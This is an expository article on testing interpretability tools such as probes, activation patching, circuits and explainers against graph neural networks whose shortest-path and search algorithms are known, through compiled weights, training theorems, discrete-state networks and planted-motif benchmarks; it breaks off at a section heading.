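# Testing interpretability tools on graph problems whose algorithms are known

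## Graph problems, the networks that solve them and the tools under test

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the computations inside neural networks and try to translate them into algorithms that people can understand. *Unboxing the Black Box*, a survey of the field by Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), describes a growing collection of tools for this purpose. For a large language model, however, researchers rarely have an independent account of the computation to check a tool's results against.

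Graph problems offer a partial way round this. In the 1950s, computer scientists devised procedures, short enough to print in full, for finding whether a route exists between two points in a network and how long the shortest one is. Small neural networks can also learn to answer these questions. *MINAR* (He, Jenne and colleagues, 2026), which searches such neural networks for the parts that compute the answers, calls this setting a natural testbed for fine-grained interpretability research.

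### Graphs, paths and distances

A graph is a set of nodes and a set of edges, each joining two nodes. In a weighted graph, every edge has a number, such as a travel time or a cost. A path is a sequence of nodes in which an edge joins each node to the next. Its length is the number of edges in it or, in a weighted graph, the sum of their weights. The distance between two nodes is the length of the shortest path between them. It is usually defined as infinite when no path exists, as in *Breadth-First Search*, lecture notes by Demaine, Ku and Solomon for an MIT algorithms course. The diameter of a graph is the largest distance between any two nodes.

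Two problems recur throughout the literature. Reachability is the problem of deciding whether any path leads from a source node s to a target node t. The shortest-path problem is to find the distance from s to t, and often the path itself; its single-source version is to find the distances from s to every node. As Demaine and colleagues note, a method for the harder shortest-path problem also solves reachability, since a node is reachable from s exactly when its distance from s is finite.

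### Three textbook procedures

*Breadth- and depth-first search, topological sort* (Nirkhe, 2025) gives a simple algorithm for reachability. It starts with a set containing only s. As long as some edge leads from a node inside the set to a node outside it, the algorithm adds the outside node. When no such edge remains, the set holds exactly the nodes reachable from s. The algorithm doesn't specify which edge to follow first, and breadth-first and depth-first search differ in that choice.

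Breadth-first search (BFS) works outward in levels. Level 0 is the source s, and each later level contains the unvisited neighbours of the level before it. A node's level is therefore its distance from s in edges, so BFS also solves the shortest-path problem on unweighted graphs. Depth-first search (DFS) follows one route as far as it can before backing up to try another. Eppstein (2024) stresses in *DFS and Connectivity* that DFS must keep a record of visited nodes, since otherwise it could go round a cycle forever. DFS reaches the same nodes as BFS, but the routes it finds may not be the shortest.

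For weighted graphs the standard example is the Bellman-Ford algorithm. Every node v keeps an estimate d_v of its distance from the source. At the start the source has 0 and all other nodes have infinity. At each step, every node looks up its neighbours' estimates from the previous step, adds the weight of the connecting edge to each, and takes the smallest result:

$$d_v \leftarrow \min_{u \in N(v)} \left( d_u + w_{uv} \right)$$

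Here N(v) is the set of neighbours of v and w_uv is the weight of the edge between u and v. A node must be able to keep its old estimate when no neighbour gives a lower one; otherwise the source would lose its own 0 at the first step. Erickson's textbook chapter *Shortest Paths* includes the old value as a separate term in the minimum. *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths* (Nerem, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gets the same effect by giving every node an edge to itself with weight zero.

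Take four nodes, s, a, b and c, with edges s–a of weight 2, s–b of weight 5, a–b of weight 1 and b–c of weight 3. Bellman-Ford then produces these estimates:

| Step | s | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 5 | ∞ |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 6 |

After step 1, each neighbour of the source has the weight of its direct edge as its distance estimate. At step 2, node b's estimate falls from 5 to 2 + 1 = 3 because the route through a is shorter. Node c updates at the same time, so it still uses b's old estimate and gets 5 + 3 = 8. At step 3, c uses b's new estimate and gets 3 + 3 = 6, and a fourth step would change nothing.

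In general, the estimate after i steps is the lowest total weight of any route that uses at most i edges. If no cycle has negative total weight, a graph with n nodes therefore needs at most n − 1 steps. The number of steps needed can exceed the graph's diameter in edges. In the example, node c is two edges from s and the diameter is 2, but the route to c with the lowest total weight has three edges, so the algorithm needs three steps to find it.

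The rows of the table form a reference trace, the list of intermediate states an algorithm passes through on a given input. *The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark* (Veličković, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2022) provides many such traces for 30 textbook algorithms, including BFS, DFS and Bellman-Ford, and calls the intermediate states "hints".

### Why a graph neural network resembles Bellman-Ford

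A graph neural network (GNN) takes a graph as its input and holds a vector of numbers for every node. Most popular designs revise these vectors by message passing. Layer ℓ computes

$$h_v^{(\ell)} = f_{\text{up}}\left( h_v^{(\ell-1)},\ \bigoplus_{u \in N(v)} f_{\text{agg}}\left( h_u^{(\ell-1)}, w_{uv} \right) \right)$$

where h_v is the vector of node v. The function f_agg turns a neighbour's vector and the weight of the connecting edge into a message. The symbol ⊕ stands for an operation that combines the messages regardless of their order, such as a sum, a maximum or a minimum, and f_up merges the result with the node's previous vector. Both functions are usually small trained networks of the ordinary feedforward kind, known as multilayer perceptrons (MLPs).

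All nodes share the same f_agg and f_up, so a network trained on graphs of six nodes will also run on graphs of two hundred, though its answers may be wrong. Information moves one edge per layer, so after three layers a node's vector can depend only on nodes within three edges of it. This is why the graph's diameter matters when choosing the network's depth.

Now let ⊕ be the minimum and let each vector hold a single number. Let f_agg add its two inputs, and let f_up pass on the minimum and ignore everything else. The equation becomes

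$$h_v^{(\ell)} = \min_{u \in N(v)} \left( h_u^{(\ell-1)} + w_{uv} \right)$$

which is the Bellman-Ford update. The network also needs a finite stand-in for infinity, and Nerem and colleagues use any number greater than the sum of all edge weights. In the four-node graph the weights add up to 11, so 12 will do. With 0 at s, 12 at the other nodes and zero-weight edges from each node to itself, three such layers reproduce the table row by row, with 12 in place of ∞.

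*What Can Neural Networks Reason About?* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term algorithmic alignment for this kind of fit. It defines a network as aligned with an algorithm if replacing the network's modules with simple functions makes the whole network simulate the algorithm. It measures alignment by multiplying the number of modules by the number of training examples that the hardest module needs to reach a given accuracy, so a smaller number means a better fit. A GNN is a good fit for shortest paths because its architecture already contains the loops over steps and nodes, and it has to learn only an addition and a minimum. A single large MLP would have to learn the loops as well.

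*Combinatorial optimization and reasoning with graph neural networks* (Cappart, Chételat and colleagues, 2021) matches the network to the algorithm part by part. The node vectors correspond to the algorithm's intermediate values, the messages to candidate solutions from each neighbour, and the aggregation to the choice among them. The same pattern appears throughout dynamic programming, a family of methods that solve a problem by combining solutions to smaller versions of it. However, *Graph Neural Networks are Dynamic Programmers* (Dudzik and Veličković, 2022) points out that Xu and colleagues demonstrated the link on only one example, Bellman-Ford, and aims to establish it more generally.

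The theory behind alignment concerns how easily a network learns. Xu and colleagues proved that better alignment lowers their bound on the number of training examples needed, but only in a simplified setting where the modules train one after another with labels for the intermediate results. Their experiments with ordinary end-to-end training were consistent with the theory. One used a game that amounts to a shortest-path problem, in which a player must defeat a chosen monster with the least total effort, and the best plan involves fighting several others first. Doubling the training set from 40,000 to 80,000 games raised the test accuracy of a four-round GNN by 23%. The same change raised the accuracy of Deep Sets, which processes each object separately and then adds up the results, by 0.2%.

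None of this establishes whether a particular trained GNN runs Bellman-Ford, or in what form. Nerem and colleagues give the example of a one-layer network with five parameters. It carries out the Bellman-Ford update whenever the inner and outer weights multiply to 1 and the constant terms cancel. Infinitely many parameter settings meet these conditions. One of them doubles every candidate distance before taking the minimum, then halves the result. Its output is correct, but a researcher who looked inside the layer for the distances would find numbers twice as large.

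### Transformers and edge lists

Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, have no connections that follow the graph. A transformer receives a sequence of tokens, so the graph has to be written out as a list of weighted edges, such as "s a 2, s b 5, a b 1, b c 3", followed by a question about s and c. Any ordering of the list describes the same graph, and the network has to learn that each "b" refers to the same node. The transformer starts with a vector for each position in the sequence and passes these vectors through a stack of layers, each with several attention heads and an MLP. For each position, an attention head computes weights over the positions available to it (in most language models, that position and the earlier ones) and brings in a weighted mixture of their contents. The MLP then processes each position separately. Heads and MLPs add their outputs to the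 vector already at a position, and this running total is called the residual stream. Later layers read their input from it, so it is an obvious place to look for stored intermediate results. A head that attends from one "b" to another could join the edge a–b to the edge b–c, but the architecture does not favour steps between neighbours the way message passing does.

### Four kinds of tool

A probe is a small model, often a linear one, that researchers train to predict a quantity from a network's internal activations. On the four-node graph, the quantity might be b's distance after the second layer. If the probe succeeds on graphs outside its training data, the activations contain that quantity in recoverable form. But the probe isn't part of the network's computation, so its success doesn't show that the network uses the quantity.

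Activation patching tests whether a network uses the information in an activation, because it intervenes in the computation. In the standard procedure described by Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, the network runs on a clean input, then on a corrupted input that changes the answer, and then on the corrupted input again with selected activations copied from the clean run. Suppose a network follows the table exactly, and the corruption raises the weight of a–b from 1 to 10. The distance of b then stays at 5, and the answer for c becomes 8. If copying b's clean second-layer activation into the corrupted run restores the answer to 6, the researcher concludes that this activation carries the distance of b that the network uses to compute the answer for c. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka also report objections to such conclusions, since an intervention can change a network's output without showing that the component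 has the role attributed to it.

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a particular behaviour. To support the claim, they typically check that the circuit still does the task with the rest of the network switched off, and that the network fails when they remove the circuit. Researchers can find circuits by patching connections one at a time, which becomes slow in large networks, or by using approximations that need less compute.

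Explainers, which are common in work on GNNs, mark the parts of an input graph on which a prediction supposedly depends. For the answer 6 at node c, a good explainer might mark s–a, a–b and b–c and leave out s–b. The marked edges would correctly identify the shortest path, but they would be an incomplete account of the computation, because Bellman-Ford also uses s–b for two provisional estimates before discarding that edge.

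### Using a known answer to test a tool

Graph problems let researchers test an interpretability tool on a network whose computation they already know. They compare the tool's output with that computation and, if the two match, ask whether the tool would also work on networks they do not understand. A failure is more informative than a success. If a method misdescribes a three-layer network on a four-node graph, there is little reason to trust it on a frontier model. Frontier models are vastly larger, receive their problems as text and learned from very different data, and any of these differences could cause a method that worked on the small network to fail.

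The test also has a problem at its first step, because textbooks describe many different algorithms that solve the task and give the same answers. Erickson presents BFS, Bellman-Ford and Dijkstra's algorithm, another classic method for weighted graphs, as versions of a single procedure that repeatedly finds an edge that would improve some node's estimate and makes the improvement, until no such edge is left. They differ in the order in which they take the edges. Dijkstra's algorithm always continues from the unfinished node with the smallest estimate. On the four-node graph it processes s, then a, then b, and by the time it reaches the edge b–c, b already has its final value of 3. The estimate for c therefore goes straight from infinity to 6, and the 8 in the table never occurs.

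Even Bellman-Ford has more than one possible trace. The table assumes that all nodes update at once, as they do in a GNN layer. Erickson's version goes through the edges one by one and uses each new estimate immediately. If it takes them in the order s–a, s–b, a–b, b–c, every distance is correct after one round. Veličković and colleagues faced the same choice when they recorded their traces, and they left out loops that a parallel network could complete in one step. A reference trace is thus one reasonable way to write down an algorithm, so a network can depart from it without making a mistake.

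Xu and colleagues encountered this ambiguity in their monster game. By their count, Bellman-Ford needs seven rounds there, but GNNs with four rounds reached 94% accuracy, compared with 95% for GNNs with seven. They explained the result with a variant that runs Bellman-Ford from the source and the target at the same time and then looks for the best meeting point, which takes about half as many rounds. On the four-node graph, this variant finds the distance of 6 between s and c after two rounds, while the ordinary version still has 8. The explanation fits the accuracy figures, but so would any other method that finishes in four rounds, so test accuracy alone cannot show which method the GNNs use.

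Veličković and colleagues point out that all sorting algorithms return the same list and can be distinguished only by their intermediate steps. A network's answers can also leave unclear which problem it is solving. He and colleagues trained a GNN on distances and reachability together and found that it determined reachability by comparing its distance estimate with a threshold. Their large test set had not exposed this shortcut. A tool that reported BFS in that network would have been wrong, even though every answer in the test set was consistent with BFS. Checking a tool therefore requires knowledge of the particular network from a source other than its answers, such as weights that researchers set by hand.

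## Which ground truth is known, and how to build a network that has it

In such a test, "ground truth" can mean four things. The table gives an example of each for the distance from s to c in the four-node graph.

| Ground truth | In the four-node graph | What a researcher can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | The distance is 6 | Whether the network solves the task |
| A reference trace | Bellman-Ford's estimates for c are ∞, ∞, 8 and 6 | Whether a probe can recover these values from the activations |
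| The part of the input that fixes the answer | The edges s–a, a–b and b–c | Whether an explainer marks these edges |
| The network's own computation | Each layer adds edge weights and takes a minimum | Whether a probe, a patching experiment, a circuit or an explainer describes this network correctly |

The correct answer, the reference trace and the decisive edges are task ground truth, which stays the same whichever network is tested. In benchmarks for explainers, the decisive part is often a planted motif, a small subgraph that the designers insert into a larger graph to determine the label. The network's own computation is model ground truth, and it changes with the network.

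The distinction matters whenever two algorithms solve the same task. Suppose one network runs Bellman-Ford, another runs Dijkstra's algorithm, and both answer 6. A researcher trains a probe to read Bellman-Ford's second-step estimates, such as the 8 for c, and the probe fails on both networks. The Bellman-Ford network contains these values, so the probe missed them, but the 8 never occurs in the Dijkstra network, so the probe is correct not to find it there. The answer, the reference trace and the decisive edges are the same in both cases, so only someone who knows which algorithm each network runs can tell that the probe made a mistake on one of them.

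A tool can also report a textbook algorithm when the network uses a different one. *Mind The Gap* (Saldyt and Kambhampati, 2025) cites research on transformers trained to compute parity, which is whether a sequence contains an odd number of 1s. One algorithm keeps a running result as it reads the sequence, and it works at any length. Another adds up the 1s and takes the remainder after division by 2. The trained transformers behaved like the second algorithm. A tool that reported the first would have misdescribed the network, even though the first is the better algorithm.

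Researchers who have a network's weights can repeat every multiplication, so in one sense they know what it computes. But they usually lack a short description of that computation in terms such as "distance" and "minimum", and a good reason to believe the description. They can get both by writing the weights themselves, by proving what a certain kind of training must produce, or by restricting the network so tightly that they can check everything it does.

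### Compiling a program into weights

Neural compilation turns a program into the parameters of a network that gives the same output as the program on every input. The idea dates from the early 1990s, and Tracr, a compiler for transformers, is a recent precedent. Saldyt and Kambhampati describe their work as the first direct compilation for GNNs. They use graph attention networks, in which each node assigns a weight to each of its neighbours and combines their vectors using those weights.

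Their source programs, which they call graph programs, begin by fixing what each component of a node's hidden vector means. For Bellman-Ford the vector has four components:

$$h = (\text{dist},\ \text{visited},\ \pi,\ \text{id})$$

The first is the node's current distance estimate. The second is 1 if the algorithm has reached the node and 0 otherwise. The third, π, is the id of the predecessor, the node just before this one on the best route found so far. The fourth is the node's own id. Ids are evenly spaced numbers, so s, a, b and c could have the ids 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75.

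A selection function then picks, for each node, the visited neighbour with the smallest sum of distance estimate and edge weight. If a node has no visited neighbour, it selects itself and stays unchanged. An update function writes the node's new vector, which contains the distance through the selected neighbour, a visited bit that becomes 1 once the search reaches the node, the neighbour's id as predecessor, and the node's own id, unchanged.

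On the four-node graph, c selects itself at the first step because its only neighbour, b, is still unvisited. At the second step, b compares the distance through s, 0 + 5, with the distance through a, 2 + 1. It selects a, and its vector becomes (3, 1, 0.25, 0.5). In the same step, c selects b, uses b's old estimate of 5, and gets (8, 1, 0.5, 0.75). The third step lowers c's estimate from 8 to 6. These estimates match the Bellman-Ford table, except that the visited bit marks unreached nodes, which the table marks with infinity.

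The compiler has to build the selection out of attention, which uses the softmax function. Softmax turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1 and gives the largest score the most weight. The compiled parameters therefore multiply each candidate distance by a large negative number. With a multiplier of −10, for example, b's candidates of 5 and 3 become scores of −50 and −30, and a, the source of the 3, receives all but about two billionths of the weight. Other large constants rule out pairs of nodes with no edge between them and make each node select itself by default.

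Saldyt and Kambhampati made two changes to the standard graph attention network. The standard network uses edge weights to set how much each node attends to each neighbour, but leaves them out of the content it passes on, so it has no natural place to add up a distance. Their first change was to add one. The second was to add a matrix of constants to the attention scores, which makes it easier for inactive nodes to keep their state. They consider neither change strictly necessary, but say that both make compilation much simpler. But the matrix has one entry for every pair of nodes, so a network that contains it works for only one size of graph.

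The smallest compiled Bellman-Ford network has a hidden vector of size 4 and about 500 parameters. Saldyt and Kambhampati extended the same pattern to build a version with vectors of size 128 and about 5 million parameters, which matches the size of the networks that researchers usually train on the CLRS benchmark. An interpretability tool can therefore be tested on the same algorithm at both scales.

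Even when the weights are set by hand, the ground truth needs checking. Saldyt and Kambhampati set the Bellman-Ford weights by hand before they had developed the program language, so the published program describes weights that already existed. One line of the program adds the edge weight to the node's own distance, but Bellman-Ford adds it to the selected neighbour's distance. This is probably an error in the listing, because the selection function a few lines below uses the neighbour's distance. Before testing a tool on such a network, a researcher should run the network on a few graphs and compare its hidden vectors with the intended states.

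The main drawback of compilation is that the resulting network looks unlike a trained one. Its weights are sparse (mostly zero), and each variable occupies a single component of the hidden vector, whereas trained networks often spread information over many components. A linear probe for distance therefore has to find only one component, and a circuit search starts with most of the connections already absent. Failure under these conditions is a serious problem for a tool, but success is only weak evidence that it would work on dense weights. Saldyt and Kambhampati note that a compiler could use denser encodings, but that earlier work on compilation had not tried this.

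Training alone does not seem to lead to the compiled solution. When the 500-parameter architecture was trained on Bellman-Ford from 1,024 random starting points, the best network reached 89% accuracy, even with both architectural changes.

Training a compiled network further to make it more realistic can destroy the ground truth. Compiled networks start at 100% accuracy, but in the two sets of runs that Saldyt and Kambhampati report, further training lowered the mean to about 81% and 82%, with a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. The best runs ended at 98% and 100%, and the outcome depended heavily on the order of the training examples. Even a network that stays accurate may no longer run the original program, so the researcher would have to establish again what it computes.

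### Proving what training must produce

A theorem can supply model ground truth for a network that learned its weights from data. In a paper presented at the Conference on Learning Theory in 2026, Nerem and colleagues prove that if a GNN comes close enough to minimizing a particular loss on a small set of graphs, it implements K steps of Bellman-Ford.

The network in the theorem combines messages by taking their minimum. It has L layers, where L is at least K, and each layer contains two MLPs of m layers with ReLU activations, which replace negative numbers with zero. Edge weights must not be negative. The input contains Bellman-Ford's starting values, with the finite stand-in for infinity. The target is the K-step distance, which is Bellman-Ford's estimate after K steps, so for K = 2 the correct output for c in the four-node graph is 8.

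The loss has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{mean absolute error} + \eta \cdot (\text{number of non-zero parameters})$$

The second part is a sparsity penalty, and η sets its strength. Let M be the total number of nodes in the training set that count towards the error. The theorem requires

$$0 < \varepsilon < \eta < \frac{1}{2M(mL + mK + K)}$$

If the loss is within ε of its global minimum, then on every permitted graph, of any size, the output h_v for node v satisfies

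$$(1 - M\varepsilon)\, d_v^{(K)} \le h_v \le (1 + M\varepsilon)\, d_v^{(K)}$$

where d_v^(K) is the true K-step distance. The detailed proof in the 2025 version by Nerem and colleagues ends with 2Mε in place of Mε, which doubles the permitted error but leaves it proportional to ε. For two steps, two layers and two-layer MLPs, the expression mL + mK + K equals 10. The condition on ε then keeps Mε below 1/20, so the outputs are within 5% of the true values, or within 10% by the looser bound.

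The proof begins by counting the non-zero parameters that Bellman-Ford needs in this architecture, which total mL + mK + K. Each of the L layers needs one parameter in each of the m layers of its update MLP, to carry the value through. K of the L layers also need one in each of the m layers of the MLP that prepares the messages, plus one extra because that MLP takes in both a neighbour's value and an edge weight. A network with these parameters makes no errors, so its loss is only the penalty.

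Two of the training graphs rule out anything smaller. The first is a single edge of weight 1. If any update MLP gave the same output for every input, the two nodes would be indistinguishable from that layer on, although their correct distances are 0 and 1. The second resembles a ladder. Edges along a rail have weight 0, edges that cross to the other rail have weight 1, and the source is at the start of one rail. After K steps, the correct distances at the far ends of the rails are 0 and 1.

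Matching nodes on the two rails have edges with the same weights, and all nodes except the first pair start with the same value. A layer that uses only edge weights, or only neighbours' values, cannot distinguish the two nodes in a matching pair. Each layer that uses both can separate one more pair along the ladder, so separating the last pair takes K such layers.

An unnecessary non-zero parameter would add η to the loss, which is more than the permitted ε. Without a necessary parameter, the network would give the same output for two nodes whose correct values differ by 1. This would add at least 1/M to the average error, more than the whole penalty and ε combined. A network within ε of the minimum loss must therefore have exactly the minimal number of non-zero parameters, in the places where Bellman-Ford needs them.

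With so few parameters, each node's vector reduces to a single number, and each message-passing step has the form

$$h_v^{(k)} = \mu_k \min_{u \in N(v)} \left( h_u^{(k-1)} + \nu_k w_{uv} \right)$$

for two constants μ_k and ν_k. The remaining training graphs are mostly paths of K + 1 edges, nearly all of weight zero. Two such paths that differ in one edge weight reveal how strongly the output depends on that weight. To keep the error low, the output must rise by almost exactly 1 for each unit of weight, wherever on the path the edge lies. This fixes the relevant products of the constants, and an induction over the K steps gives the error bound for all other graphs.

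As in the five-parameter network, the individual constants are free, but here one layer can pass scaled values to the next. With K = 2, a network could use μ₁ = 2, ν₁ = 1, μ₂ = ½ and ν₂ = 2. On the four-node graph, its first layer would give 4 for a and 10 for b, twice the Bellman-Ford estimates. For b, the second layer would take the smaller of 0 + 2·5 and 4 + 2·1, halve it and output the correct distance, 3. Nerem and colleagues observed trained two-layer networks approaching this family of solutions, with the second layer undoing the first layer's scaling. A probe on an intermediate layer should therefore test for distances up to a constant factor. The target for a circuit search is more exact, because the theorem fixes the number of non-zero parameters.

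Gradient descent cannot minimize this loss directly, because a count of non-zero parameters has no useful gradient. Nerem and colleagues instead penalized the sum of the parameters' absolute values, then calculated the original loss to check whether the network met the theorem's condition. Networks trained with the penalty met it. However, Fetrat Qharabagh, Back de Luca and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks* that the theorem does not guarantee that training will produce a network that meets this condition. Researchers therefore have to check each network separately. The check takes little compute, since the minimum of the loss has an exact formula and the required training graphs are small.

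The result depends on the penalty. Nerem and colleagues trained a one-layer network on a single Bellman-Ford step, with and without the penalty. Both versions reached a training error of 0.002. On a test set of cycles, complete graphs and random graphs, the average relative error was 0.00008 with the penalty and 0.212 without it. The two versions had therefore learned different functions despite having the same training error, and the theorem covers only the version trained with the penalty.

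This also limits how natural the test is. The certified network learned its weights, but it is about as sparse as a compiled one. The theorem does not cover an ordinary dense network trained without the penalty, other architectures, or other algorithms.

*Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?* (Wittig, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach. For Bellman-Ford, the extended method needs only K + 1 training paths, and its penalty is a weighted sum of absolute values that gradient descent can handle directly. However, the network must have exactly K layers and pass a single number in each message, and both the penalty's strength and the training set's edge weights grow exponentially with K.

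They also prove a general theorem for a much wider range of algorithms, including many forms of dynamic programming. The proof relies on training examples that cover the space of possible inputs densely enough, and on a limit to how fast the network's output can change between them. It doesn't depend on which algorithm the network runs internally. The theorem can guarantee nearly correct answers on graphs of every size, but two networks that run different algorithms could both meet that guarantee, so it provides only task ground truth for testing an interpretability tool.

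Fetrat Qharabagh and colleagues instead put the algorithm itself in the training data. They train MLPs on binary instructions for a single node, each specifying the bits to write when a certain pattern of bits appears. They then use the average of many such MLPs as the update function of a GNN and round its output to 0 or 1 after every step. They prove that the GNN can execute BFS, DFS and Bellman-Ford without error, with a probability as close to 1 as desired. The proof assumes infinitely wide MLPs, limited numerical precision and a maximum number of neighbours per node. It establishes the state of every node after every step, but not how the units inside the MLPs produce it. A researcher could therefore use this ground truth to check a probe on the node states, but not a proposed circuit within an MLP.

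### Restricting the network to a finite set of states

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, change the architecture so that its behaviour is simple enough to check case by case. In an ordinary GNN, a node's vector can take infinitely many values, and a larger graph may produce values that never occurred in training. Once trained, their network puts every node and edge in one of a fixed number of states after each step. During training it can use soft mixtures of these states, which a gradually falling temperature pushes towards a single state.

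Attention passes each node a message from exactly one neighbour or from the node itself, so adding neighbours cannot dilute the message. The node's next state depends only on its current state and that message.

Edge weights and distances don't fit into a finite set, so the network handles them separately. They can influence which neighbour a node selects, but only by breaking ties between equally important states. The content of the message never includes them. To change a number, the network chooses among a few fixed operations. For the number s_i at node i, the rule is

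$$s_i^{t+1} = \text{inc}(x_i^t) + \text{keep}(x_i^t)\, s_i^t + \sum_{j \in N(i)} \text{push}(e_{ji}^t)\, s_{ji}^t$$

Here x_i is the state of the node, e_ji is the state of the edge from j to i, and s_ji is the number stored on that edge. The functions inc, keep and push return 0 or 1, so a node can add 1, keep its old number and receive numbers from its edges, in any combination. The network has to learn when to add two distances, but the addition itself is exact.

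Rodionov and Prokhorenkova trained the network to reproduce the intermediate states of six algorithms, including BFS, DFS and Dijkstra's algorithm, on graphs of at most 16 nodes. It scored 100% on all six when tested on graphs of up to 1,600 nodes. For shortest paths on 1,600-node graphs, the better of two ordinary GNNs got 84.5% of the nodes right but solved no graph completely.

The perfect scores are evidence only about the network's answers. The model ground truth comes from a later check by Rodionov and Prokhorenkova. Because there are finitely many states and messages, they could list every combination and verify that the network moves to the correct next state. Four states and four possible messages, for example, would give 16 cases for the nodes. They also verified that, for every pair of states, marking an edge as having the best weight increases the attention it receives. If all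 these cases are correct, every step follows the algorithm on every graph, whatever its size.

The resulting table of transitions is useful for checking activation patching. If a researcher replaces one node's state with another, the table shows exactly what should happen at the next step, so a patching result that differs must contain an error. The network is an easier test for probes, because it already stores each state as a separate category. As with the instruction-trained GNN, the ground truth isn't known for the units inside the MLPs that compute the transitions.

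The drawback is that the researcher studies a different kind of network. When Rodionov and Prokhorenkova removed the finite states and kept the rest of the design, performance on all tasks fell to the level of the ordinary GNNs or below. The restriction therefore changes what the network learns as well as making it easier to read. It also removes abilities that attention normally provides. For example, a node that receives only one message cannot average its neighbours' values in a single step, and the design cannot express some of the steps in the CLRS traces. A tool that works on this network has not been tested on the soft, overlapping activations of an ordinary one.

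The method also depends on the reference trace, since training specifies which state the network should enter at each step. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova tried to train networks without this supervision for BFS, where a short run and a few states should suffice. None achieved a perfect validation score. Among the best networks, one with k states tended to use them to number the levels outward from the source. Most of its correct answers were in the first k levels, and beyond that its state changes no longer followed BFS. They argue that using extremely few states would rule out this shortcut. BFS needs only two node states and two edge states, which are too few to number the levels, so a perfect score on sufficiently varied graphs would imply that the network works on graphs of any size.

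## Planted subgraphs and networks that ignore them

Few researchers test explainers on networks whose computation they already know. The usual test is to plant a motif in a random graph, train a GNN to recognize it, and treat the motif as ground truth, scoring explainers on whether they mark it. This assumes that the trained network uses the whole motif, but several studies have found networks that do not.

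### The standard test

Two common datasets, BA-Shapes and BA-2Motifs, start from random graphs generated by the Barabási-Albert (BA) model, which adds nodes one at a time and tends to connect each new one to nodes that already have many connections. Their main motif is a "house" of five nodes and six edges, a square with a triangle on top.

BA-Shapes is a single large graph, built by attaching 80 houses to random nodes of a 300-node base graph and then adding one random edge for every ten nodes as noise (Himmelhuber, Joblin and colleagues, 2021, *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations*). The network sorts the nodes into four classes: the top of a house, its shoulder, its bottom corners, and nodes outside any house. The expected explanation for every node in a house is the whole house.

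BA-2Motifs consists of 1,000 graphs with an average of 25 nodes, according to *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* (2026). Each graph has either a house or a five-node cycle attached to its base, and the network has to tell the two classes apart.

The explainer then gives every edge or node an importance score. GNNExplainer, which appears in most comparisons, looks for a small subgraph that preserves as much information as possible about the network's prediction. To grade the result, researchers usually compute the area under the ROC curve (AUC). For edges, this compares a randomly chosen motif edge with a randomly chosen edge from the rest of the graph:

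$$\text{AUC} = P(\text{the motif edge scores higher}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(\text{the two scores tie})$$

A perfect explainer gets 1 and random scores give about 0.5. *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (Longa, Azzolin and colleagues, 2024) calls this measure plausibility because it compares the explanation with what a person would expect.

The AUC can be high even when the explanation is poor. Most edges lie outside the motif, so an explainer gets much of its score from rejecting easy edges. For nodes at the top of a house, Himmelhuber and colleagues measured an average AUC of 0.98 for GNNExplainer. The area under the precision-recall curve, which depends on how many of the highly scored edges belong to the motif, was only 0.69. For shoulder nodes, the two figures were 0.98 and 0.51.

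They also criticize the habit of cutting explanations down to the size of the planted motif, since a user would not know that size. When they cut GNNExplainer's explanations to six edges and fed them back into the network, the predicted class changed for 66% of the nodes at the top of a house motif.

### How a correct explainer can get a low score

Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021) raised a more basic objection in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*. If a trained network doesn't use the motif, an explainer that describes the network correctly will not find it, and will get a lower score on the test as a result.

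They describe several ways this can happen. A network can learn to recognize only one of two classes and give the other as its default answer, through a constant bias term. No part of a graph in the default class then explains the answer. A graph can also contain redundant evidence, such as two clues that would each be enough, and the network may use only one of them. A network may follow some other rule altogether if its accuracy is low or its architecture is poorly suited to the intended rule. Planted explanations can also cause the opposite error when they are so easy to find that a trivial method gets a high score. On some existing benchmarks, marking random nodes or edges is enough, as Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2022) point out in *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks*.

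The effect on the scores is easy to calculate for a small example. In a graph like those in BA-2Motifs, the base might be a 20-node tree, which has 19 edges. One more edge joins it to a house with six edges, for a total of 26. Suppose a network predicts "house" whenever the graph contains a triangle. (Message passing cannot detect triangles in every graph if all nodes start with the same vector, so suppose the nodes also have ids.) The network has perfect accuracy, because neither the base nor the five-node cycle used in the other class contains a triangle.

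A faithful explainer gives the three triangle edges a score of 1 and all other edges 0. Half of the house's edges score higher than all 20 edges outside it, and the other half tie with them, so the AUC is 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. An unfaithful explainer marks the four edges of the square, which include only one of the triangle's three edges. Its AUC is 4/6 + ½ · 2/6 = 0.83. An explainer that marks the whole house has an AUC of 1.

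| Edges marked | AUC against the house | AUC against the triangle |
|---|---|---|
| Triangle | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Square | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| Whole house | 1.00 | 0.93 |

The standard test ranks the only fully correct explanation last. The right-hand column gives the correct ranking, but researchers can calculate it only if they know that the network detects triangles.

Faber and colleagues proposed three replacement tests meant to make the network depend on the expected evidence. One of them, the infection test, is a shortest-path problem. Some nodes of a random directed graph are infected, and each node's label is its distance from the nearest infected node, with all distances of four or more in one class. Longa and colleagues used a simpler version with 1,000 nodes, 50 of them infected, and three classes: infected, one or two steps away, and farther. For a node two steps away, the expected explanation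 is a two-edge path from an infected node, and both edges are needed. If there are several such paths, Longa and colleagues use the one that gives the explainer its best score.

Nodes in the farthest class have no such path. To apply the intended rule, a network has to check every route of up to two edges into the node, so the expected explanation consists of all those routes. Longa and colleagues concluded that most of their networks instead treated this class as the default, so the bias problem can recur even in a test designed to avoid it.

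In the community test, the network must identify which densely connected group a node belongs to, and many edges each supply a little of the evidence. The saturation test covers negative evidence, meaning edges that count against the predicted class. It also covers networks so confident that small changes to the input barely affect their output. For such networks, a gradient-based explainer can give almost no importance to evidence that the network used.

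### Trained networks that use something else

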